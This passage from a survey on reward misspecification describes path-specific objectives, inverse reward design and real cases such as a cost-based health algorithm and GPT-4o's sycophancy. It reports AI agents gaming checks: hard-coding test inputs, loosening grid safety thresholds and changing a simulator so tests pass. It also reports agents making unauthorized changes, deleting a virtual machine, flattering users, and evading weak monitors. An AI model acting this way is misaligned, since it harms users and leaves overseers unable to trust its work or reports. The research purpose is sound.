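In both benchmarks, agents took such actions in runs that looked successful. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without causing the specific harm being tested for. The researchers had reworded tasks until weaker agents caused harm, then kept 150 of the 1,046 resulting cases. The results therefore show that stronger agents often fail to avoid harms that weaker ones cause, but they don't estimate how often harm happens in ordinary use.

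The tasks in the office benchmark weren't selected this way. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the 11 models tested made changes the user hadn't authorized. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. Both percentages include unauthorized changes that would have done no harm.

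### Taking an effect out of the score

A designer can remove a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions without deciding which opinions are good. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of what users liked before the system influenced them. Changing a user's opinions then doesn't improve the recommender's score. Because the model has to predict what users would click on before that influence, they propose training it on how people respond to posts offered individually.

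*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this idea. It calls a variable *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate variable had taken the value it would have had under some default action. The agent still gets credit for the action's other effects.

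If the calm post is the default in the example with two posts, it still scores 30. The polarizing post loses the 10 clicks that came from changed opinions and scores 25, so the system now chooses the calm one.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. A path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the short path, which makes pushing pointless, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to changes that it didn't set out to cause.

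A designer could simply penalize pushing people into rivers. The method is meant for variables where nobody can write down the right penalty, but it requires other knowledge:

- The designer has to know the causal diagram and be able to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is hard for something like a belief.
- Somebody has to decide which variables are delicate, and this is partly an ethical choice.
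- The designer needs an estimate of how the variable would have developed by default. The most principled way is to simulate a trusted policy. Otherwise, the designer can assume a rule for how the variable changes by itself, or hold it at its present value.

Experiments can't provide this last estimate when effects extend over several steps. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user visit more often. The user then clicks more, which should count toward the score, but also sees more posts and changes opinions further, which should not. To separate these effects, an experiment would need the same user to both visit more often and not visit more often, which is impossible. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulations or additional assumptions.

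### Why the variable may still drift

Suppose the polarizing post is more interesting than before and gets 32 clicks from its content alone. With the effect of opinions removed from the score, it still beats the calm post by 32 to 30. The system therefore shows it, and users' opinions change as much as they would have under the ordinary objective. The change in opinions no longer contributes to the score, but it still happens as a by-product of showing the post.

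For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a project prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A path-specific objective instead removes the motive for an attack but does not prevent accidents.

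In a simulation where users become more interested in whatever topics a recommender shows them, the method slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy under all three ways of estimating the default. But preferences kept drifting, and even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so recommending accurately was enough to change their preferences.

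Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. This is weak evidence that they would withstand a recommender that chooses what each person reads every day. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that proving a variable stable is much harder than proving it unstable, which takes only one counterexample.

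Path-specific objectives are even less effective against competition. If the designer declares diversity delicate and fixes it at its default value, no action's score changes, because clicks do not depend on diversity. The system will still fill every slot with familiar content. Declaring the slots delicate would remove this incentive, but it would also stop rewarding the system for choosing what to put in them.

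### More capable agents

The outcomes an agent can affect depend on its available actions and on whether it can find the combinations of actions that produce them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. They enlarged the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000 and measured how the true reward changed.

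| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game (*Riverraid*) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One of the traffic proxies is average speed. Every network could accelerate and brake, but only the larger ones learned to block the ramp. Smaller networks let cars merge, which slightly slowed the other cars. Average speed also led cars to block ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests.

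Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the cars could control their acceleration. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

The pandemic and insulin results are less clear-cut. The larger pandemic network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The researchers count this as a failure because the proxy omits the political damage from restricting people before infections are visible. The larger insulin network reduced patients' health risk, but the researchers defined true reward as cost to a patient with little money. At their prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, its treatment costs more overall only if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents, and many patients might prefer it even then.

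In the Atari game, larger networks did not reduce the true reward. One proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score. However, longer training on the other proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, eventually reduced the true reward.

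Not every test from 2026 found that greater capability makes the problem worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam did better on the hidden tests, but none did as well on them as on the visible ones.

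The gap shrinks as agents improve, as expected, since a weak agent may fail the hidden tests simply because it can't build a working program. This doesn't contradict the traffic result, because greater ability helps an agent both achieve outcomes that go together with the score and find ways to sacrifice outcomes that don't. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and additional search didn't reliably reduce it. In place of a real compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line program that hard-coded the test inputs.

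*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in its coding environment, reward hacking appeared only in models that were above a certain size and had developed a measurable ability to reason about the evaluator and how to exploit it.

Comparisons between different models are poor evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that warns against using them this way, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and its relative R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. In the office tests, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each achieved the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Training seems to have a large influence on what an agent does to an omitted outcome, within the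 limits set by its capability.

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the records were linked to one another or spread across several tools. This is only an association, but it would be expected if each connection gives the agent something else to disturb.

### Whether the principal can undo the harm

Omitting an outcome from the objective is less risky when the principal can quickly reverse the agent's mistakes. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an operator can always roll back an agent's context by deleting the latest material, but can only partly restore the outside world. The paper classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating for it would take too many resources.

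Reversibility depends on the setting as well as the action. A deleted file can be restored if the system has a backup, but is otherwise lost permanently. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, therefore accounts for the means of recovery each deployment provides. Even a successful reversal can leave effects behind, since people may remember a public message after the agent deletes it. In a test described in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, an action the paper calls irreversible.

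Letting an agent return to an earlier state can greatly reduce failures. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds a rollback step to Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two benchmark environments. But unlike a simulator, which can restore an earlier state exactly, a platform can't do the same for a community whose members have left.

Irreversibility is also separate from task difficulty. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies the size of a trap that pulls a simulated robot in more strongly than its motors can push it out. The safe route to the goal always stays open, so a robot that takes it faces the same task whatever the trap's size, but mistakes become harder to recover from as the trap grows. A designer who looked only at successful runs would see no difference between a large trap and a small one.

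When harm is reversible, the outcome depends on whether the principal responds in time. Suppose a platform's diversity starts at 6 and the recommender lowers it by 0.1 a day. A principal who checks after 30 days finds it at 3 and can still step in, but one who first checks after 90 days finds that it reached zero a month earlier. The principal can check more often or slow the agent down, for instance by limiting the changes it may make between revisions of its objective.

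Neither helps much if the harm appears suddenly. Pan and colleagues found that behavior changed abruptly between one network size and the next, with little warning. A company that replaces a small model with a larger one could therefore go from acceptable behavior to harmful behavior in a single update. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. On at least one of the five tasks, each detector had less than a 60% chance of rating a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

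Delayed harm also leaves the principal less time to respond. Neth points out that true value may also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent. If an online community becomes hostile during an election, the platform's operators may not be able to tell whether the recommender caused the hostility.

The same outside influences can sometimes protect an omitted outcome. Video creators may keep uploading unfamiliar material and users may keep searching for it, so that diversity never reaches its lower bound whatever the recommender does. Neth accepts that an agent's lack of control might prevent proxy failure, but thinks it unwise to rely on this, because outside events would have to keep favoring the principal. Those events could equally push the world into a state where raising the proxy no longer helps. The agent may also gain more control, as when a recommender learns to generate its own videos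 and no longer depends on what creators upload.

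## What the principal and the agent know

An agent that can harm an outcome its objective omits may still be safe to use if the principal knows enough to restrict it or to stop it in time. The agent's own knowledge can also help if it affects what the agent does.

### Four things a principal can know

Principals often know some things about an omitted outcome and not others, and each kind of knowledge supports different safeguards.

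| What the principal knows | Protection it makes possible | What its absence rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes matter | Looking for a measure, or choosing safeguards for that outcome | Any protection aimed at that outcome |
| Their current levels | Scoring them or setting a minimum | Noticing that one has fallen too far |
| Whether true value is rising or falling | Stopping the agent, even if nobody knows what went wrong | Telling good trades from bad ones |
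| How the agent's actions affect them | Forbidding harmful actions in advance | Predicting harm, or tracing it to the agent |

A designer who knows that community well-being matters can look for ways to measure it, or treat it as a delicate variable in the meantime. But if the designer has never thought about readable captions, only a general restriction can protect them, such as a limit on how much of the page the agent may change at once.

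If the principal also knows an outcome's level, the principal can set a minimum for it. Suppose the designer of the first platform in the recommender example requires diversity and well-being to stay at 4 or above. The agent then ends at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), and true value is 19.66 instead of 14.14. The designer can get this benefit without knowing exactly what diversity is worth.

The principal can also be wrong about the level of a quantity, such as crime. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of police forces that use a model to predict where crime will happen. The model learns from arrests, which depend heavily on where officers patrol. More patrols in a neighborhood lead to more arrests there, so the model predicts more crime and the force sends still more officers. A force that reads these figures as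 the level of crime is mistaken, because they largely reflect its own patrols.

A principal can know the levels accurately and still not know whether things are getting better. In the recommender example, trading diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement quality raises true value until the levels reach (5, 5, 5, 5), then lowers it. A principal who sees all four levels but doesn't know their relative worth can't tell when the trade starts lowering true value. Another principal might measure none of the four but learn from users that the platform is getting worse. That principal would have enough reason to stop the agent but wouldn't know what to repair.

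An example from Marklund and colleagues shows why the principal also needs to know how the agent gets its results. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operator knows that a major blackout would be terrible and can see that outages are down. An operator who also knew about the thresholds could forbid such changes before anything happened, instead of perhaps finding out about them from a blackout.

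### Observing an outcome without being able to score it

A principal may know an outcome's level and still be unable to include it in the objective. The theory of incomplete contracts distinguishes what the parties can *observe* from what they can *verify*, or prove to a court or other enforcer at reasonable cost. A homeowner can see that a contractor is rude, but a clause requiring courtesy is of little use if no court could decide whether the contractor broke it.

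Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that the counterpart in AI is a reward that designers can't implement with known learning techniques. For example, a moderator who reads a forum every day may notice that it is becoming crueler, but the ranking system's objective still omits cruelty because the moderator can't grade every choice the system makes in training.

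People sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate, or because a court can fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a designer can similarly release a system and plan to improve its reward. This is reasonable if the principal can notice and reverse any harm done in the meantime.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest scoring an outcome by its consequences. When a contract can't cover everything, economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, who then has a stake in everything that affects its profits. Similarly, a system that tags photos on a social network could be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue as well as for its tags, and penalized for bad publicity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think Google probably suffered on all these measures when its tagging software labeled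 Black people as gorillas.

This could protect outcomes that nobody listed, but only if they affect how well the company does. Harassment of people who don't use the platform might never affect its revenue. The signal would also be weak, since one photo tag hardly changes the size of a network.

### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent that treats its objective as complete has no reason to protect outcomes the objective omits, however much it knows about them. LaCroix writes that a model can't distinguish the proxy from the task it approximates. That is true of a system that maximizes a fixed score, but a designer can also build an agent that is uncertain about what its score was meant to achieve.

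*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward includes no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on the terrain Alice considered. The robot therefore can't infer from her choice of reward whether she wants it to avoid lava, and it should be uncertain about this.

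*Inverse reward design* assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behavior in the environments they have in mind. The probability that a designer states a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × expected true value of the behavior it produces in training),

where β describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backward from the stated reward to a probability for each possible true reward. An exact calculation would have to cover every reward the designer could have stated, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

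The agent also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a long route takes 8 steps and avoids it. The agent assigns equal probability to the lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10.

| How the robot evaluates a route | Short route | Long route | Choice |
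|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward, taken literally | 16 | 12 | Short |
| Average over possible rewards | 16 | 12 | Short |
| Worst possible reward | 6 | 12 | Long |

Averaging over the plausible rewards doesn't change the robot's plan here, because the possible gains and losses cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of those rewards.

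"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in simulated grid worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. In the easier versions, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw measurements of each square, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

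A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that it would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions.

A more serious problem for a recommender is that diversity, unlike lava, is present throughout training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and that the stated reward leads to approximately optimal behavior in training. If diversity falls in training and the designer still leaves it out of the reward, an agent that makes these assumptions will conclude that diversity doesn't matter.

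Suppose the agent initially thinks diversity is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth as much as revenue. In training, a score based on revenue alone leads to revenue of 10 and diversity of 0, while a score that includes both leads to 7 of each. The designer chooses revenue alone. With β = 1, the agent's probability that diversity matters falls from 50% to about 2%.

This conclusion would be wrong if the designer left out diversity because it cost too much to measure. If the agent knew that the designer had no way to score diversity, the omission would not be evidence against diversity, and the probability would stay at 50%. Designers who use this method should therefore tell the agent which outcomes they wanted to score but couldn't.

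*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a method that trains the agent against a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one. This avoids the question of why a designer chose a reward, but someone still has to decide how strong a correlation to assume.

### Learning from the state of the world

An agent can also look to its surroundings for evidence of what people want. If a room contains an intact vase that would be easy to knock over, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm.

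For each possible reward, the algorithm calculates how likely a person pursuing it would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it. This calculation adds up the probabilities of all the paths the person could have taken before the robot arrived. The algorithm then looks for the reward that best explains the room's present state and adds it to the reward the designer stated.

Shah and colleagues compared this with three other approaches in small simulated environments. One robot followed only the stated reward, another was penalized for any change to the features of the initial state, and a third was penalized for making other states harder to reach.

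| Task | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Do the same without breaking a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Harvest apples when the stated reward is zero | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Reach a door and, unasked, keep a train supplied with batteries | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
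| Avoid a vase that was far from the person's path | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the second task, the robot with a penalty for change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. The algorithm did better by inferring which changes mattered to people, but it failed in the last task because the person never had a reason to go near the vase. An intact vase is evidence of a preference only if somebody had a chance to break it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where the person had started, it considered paths that would have led through the vase, and it avoided the vase.

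The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long people have been acting. If it wrongly assumes that someone has spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it will infer that the person doesn't much want apples. Shah and colleagues gave the robot a complete model of how each environment worked and a hand-written list of features, which nobody could provide for a real platform.

Some things people value exist without any effort on their part. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did nothing to put there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. Content diversity may be similar. A chronological feed can be diverse simply because nobody has tried to change it. If its operators chose not to narrow it when they could have made more money by doing so, that is evidence that they value diversity. Otherwise, the algorithm can infer little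 about their preferences from the feed. The evidence that well-being is valued is stronger on a platform whose moderators have spent years removing abuse.

### What language models know

Language models learn from a large body of human writing, so they can probably list many outcomes that a designer has forgotten. If a designer asks a model what could go wrong with a feed scored on clicks, the answer is likely to include diversity and harassment. This helps the principal find out which outcomes matter, but the model may not protect those outcomes when its own score omits them.

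Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the robot that knocks over a vase with a person whose contract pays only for moving boxes. The person will walk around the vase because law and custom add *implied terms* to the contract. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel guilty. To behave similarly, a robot would have to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that predicted condemnation against an action when choosing what to do.

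Suppose a model chooses between the polarizing post, which gets 35 clicks, and the calm one, which gets 30. It correctly predicts that 90% of people would object to showing the first post and 10% would object to showing the second. If its objective counts only clicks, it shows the polarizing post. If the objective also subtracts k clicks times the share of people who object, the same predictions lead it to show the calm post when k is greater than 6.25.

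Language models plausibly have much of the first ability, but it is less certain that they have the second. The coding agent that emptied a user's source file would probably have answered, if asked, that people want to keep their files.

A designer could instead add the model's predictions of disapproval to the score. Those predictions would also be a proxy, and an agent under enough optimization pressure might look for harmful posts that the model wrongly predicts people will accept. General knowledge of human values doesn't settle every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that nobody may care about a broken vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but that people may care a great deal if the vase is sacred.

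### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the principal's values an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. They measure this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They define an outcome as a whole *history*, such as every request, log and piece of data that a coding agent will ever receive, rather than a single variable like diversity.

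The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so doesn't know which histories the agent will be able to bring about. The *attainability* of a history is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could produce it. *Expected attainability* is the average of this probability over the environments the agent might face. The expected attainability of an exact history is usually tiny, because the history includes details such as users' future requests, and users will almost certainly ask for something else.

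According to Theorem 1, an objective that keeps expected true value at or above a safety threshold V must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about true value. Here p is the highest expected attainability of any history. The baseline term b describes what happens when a capable agent maximizes an objective that contains no information about the principal's values. It is the expected true value under the best such objective, plus half the standard deviation.

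The factor in square brackets is a KL divergence, which is larger when safe histories are rarer and therefore take more information to identify. The other factor, 1/p, is roughly the number of safe histories the designer has to identify. Suppose each history has a one in ten chance of being attainable. If the objective ranks only one safe history at the top, the agent will usually be unable to attain it and will move on to the next one, which could be terrible. On average, the agent has to go through ten histories to find one it can attain, so the designer needs to put about ten safe ones at the top.

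With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the bracketed factor is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. If the highest expected attainability is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.33 million bits.

| Baseline term | Highest expected attainability | Minimum information | Storage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits | 0.3 kilobytes |
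| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.64 million bits | 0.7 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.33 billion bits | 0.3 gigabytes |

Attainability affects the result much more than the baseline does. Supplying 2.33 million bits would take a designer at least 2.33 million choices between pairs of options, since each choice supplies at most one bit. But 2.33 million bits is only about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photos take up, and a designer with a large body of text about human values might be able to supply that much. The theorem gives only a minimum, so an objective with this much information could still be unsafe.

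Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for their coding agent, for which specifying one history might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of histories. This seems to confuse the information needed to write down one exact history, which may be terabytes, with the information needed to find any safe history, which is what the bracketed factor depends on. If one in a thousand histories were safe, about 10 bits would suffice, however long the histories were. For the factor to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. Safe histories might be that rare among all possible sequences of data, since most sequences are gibberish. But then a principal could rule out most of the unsafe ones with a very short description, which Theorem 1 doesn't allow.

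### When one judgment covers many histories

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different histories are independent, which is unrealistic. Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting histories into known groups. Histories in the same group are equally good, but the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the highest expected attainability of any group, where a group's attainability is the agent's chance of producing one of its histories.

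Grouping should help, because an agent that can't produce one history may be able to produce another in the same group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping makes little difference, but they assume that either all the histories in a group are attainable or none are. The table compares this assumption with the opposite one, that each history's attainability is independent of the others. Each history has a one in a million chance of being attainable, and the agent can produce any attainable history with certainty.

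| Histories in each group | Minimum bits if all or none are attainable | Minimum bits if attainability is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 million | 2.33 million |
| 1,000 | 2.33 million | 2,330 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.33 million | 3.7 |

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If no cure for a disease exists, every history in which the agent finds one is unattainable. But two histories that differ only in whether a user types "please" in a request are equally good, and the user will do one or the other, so one being unattainable doesn't make the other unattainable. The coding agent's histories contain many such details, which suggests that grouping could reduce the requirement a great deal. Broad principles that apply across groups might reduce it further, but Theorem 2 doesn't cover them.

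Both theorems also assume that what is attainable is independent of what the principal values. This is doubtful in a world that people have already shaped. In a city with a working electricity grid, for instance, histories in which the lights stay on are better than most and easier to bring about.

Inverse reward design can't avoid the bound by itself, because an objective that the agent computes from the designer's information can't contain more information about the principal's values than the designer supplied. The theorems don't apply to an agent that learns preferences from the state of the world, because it has another source of information. They also don't apply if the designer keeps updating the objective as the agent works, or limits the agent's capabilities.

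## Evidence from health care, social media and language models

Researchers using a mathematical model choose which outcomes the objective omits and can calculate what happens to them, but in a real system they have to measure an omitted outcome and work out why it is poor. Optimizing the proxy may have damaged the outcome, but the outcome may also have been just as poor beforehand, or the system may lack the skill to do better. Studies of hospitals, social media and language models vary in how well they can distinguish between these explanations.

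### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the help is expensive, they use software to decide who should get it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that ranks patients by the predicted cost of their care. Cost is the proxy, and the omitted outcome is how sick a patient is. The two are correlated because sicker people usually receive more care.

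The researchers obtained scores, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015, and compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore understate their needs. The algorithm already did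 not use race as an input, so withholding patients' race would not help.

The developer could have measured illness, because the algorithm's inputs already included diagnosis codes. To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each algorithm ranked highest.

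| Target | Share of the group who are Black | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion who were Black. The selected group was sicker but had lower costs. With limited places, choosing more of the sickest patients means leaving out some of those with the highest costs. This tradeoff is fairly small, because many patients are both sick and expensive.

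The study's best-known figure is an increase in the proportion of Black patients above the cutoff, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The researchers didn't get this figure by training on a new target, and no hospital enrolled patients this way.

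Doctors, who could see patients' health records, also helped decide who joined the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Selecting the same number of patients purely by predicted cost would have made that share 17.2%, and selecting them by predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%. The doctors' knowledge of the omitted outcome therefore corrected only a small part of the problem.

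When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result also comes from existing records, not new enrollment.

In October 2019, New York's health and insurance regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to either show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule requiring federally funded health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. Neither step shows that more Black patients received help.

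Choosing sicker patients under the new target may improve health less than expected, because health systems are assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. Neither cost nor illness directly measures how much a patient is likely to benefit from the program. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that accurate predictions don't always lead to better outcomes. One of their examples is a Wisconsin system for identifying students likely to drop out of school, which seems to have had little or no effect on students' success.

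The health care algorithm's objective gave no weight to illness, and that omission explains much of the result, since changing the target helped. But the gap between cost and need was already in the data, and the algorithm carried it into decisions about who got help.

### Engagement and what users want

Twitter's ranking algorithm used predicted engagement, such as likes and replies, as a proxy. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied how the algorithm affected an outcome this proxy omitted, whether users wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose.

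In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users, the tweets that the algorithm ranked highest for that user and the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated tweets from both sets. Twitter could have run the same survey, though not for every tweet it ranked.

| Political tweets | Chosen by the algorithm | Latest tweets |
|---|---|---|
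| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility toward a political out-group | 46% | 38% |

Users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose overall, but they didn't prefer the political tweets it chose. The algorithm's choices also made them feel worse about their political opponents. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, where people often reply to things they dislike.

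Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to rate tweets from their own side more highly. Switching to stated preferences would therefore protect one omitted outcome but might harm another, the diversity of political views in the feed.

Ranking by engagement probably caused the difference from the latest tweets, since both sets came from the same users at about the same time. However, the latest tweets aren't a neutral baseline, because they favor accounts that post often. The study covers only what the algorithm selected from existing tweets, so it can't show whether people began writing angrier tweets to rank higher, or whether users became less satisfied over months.

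### Reward models and a flattering chatbot

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, provides early evidence from language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true value of an answer. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimized a language model's answers to score well on these smaller models. The answers' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

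One way to optimize is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the large model's score roughly follows

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

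If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which requires choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls to zero at d = 4, which requires choosing the best of about 24 million. Best-of-n sampling could therefore go well past the peak and still do better than no optimization.

This is clear evidence that optimization can lower true value, because the true score fell when the researchers increased the optimization. The small reward models were trained to predict the same score the researchers cared about, but made mistakes, and larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The result therefore isn't evidence about omission.

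A similar problem reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in two posts, "Sycophancy in GPT-4o" and "Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy".

According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The proxy was therefore immediate approval, which did not measure whether an answer served the user well in the longer run. OpenAI could have tested for flattery before the release, but its launch checks did not include such a test. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

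OpenAI believed that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, training already included some protection against flattery and the update weakened it too much, which is closer to weighting the rewards badly than to omitting the outcome entirely. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so its account is plausible but hard to check.

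### Training on simulated users

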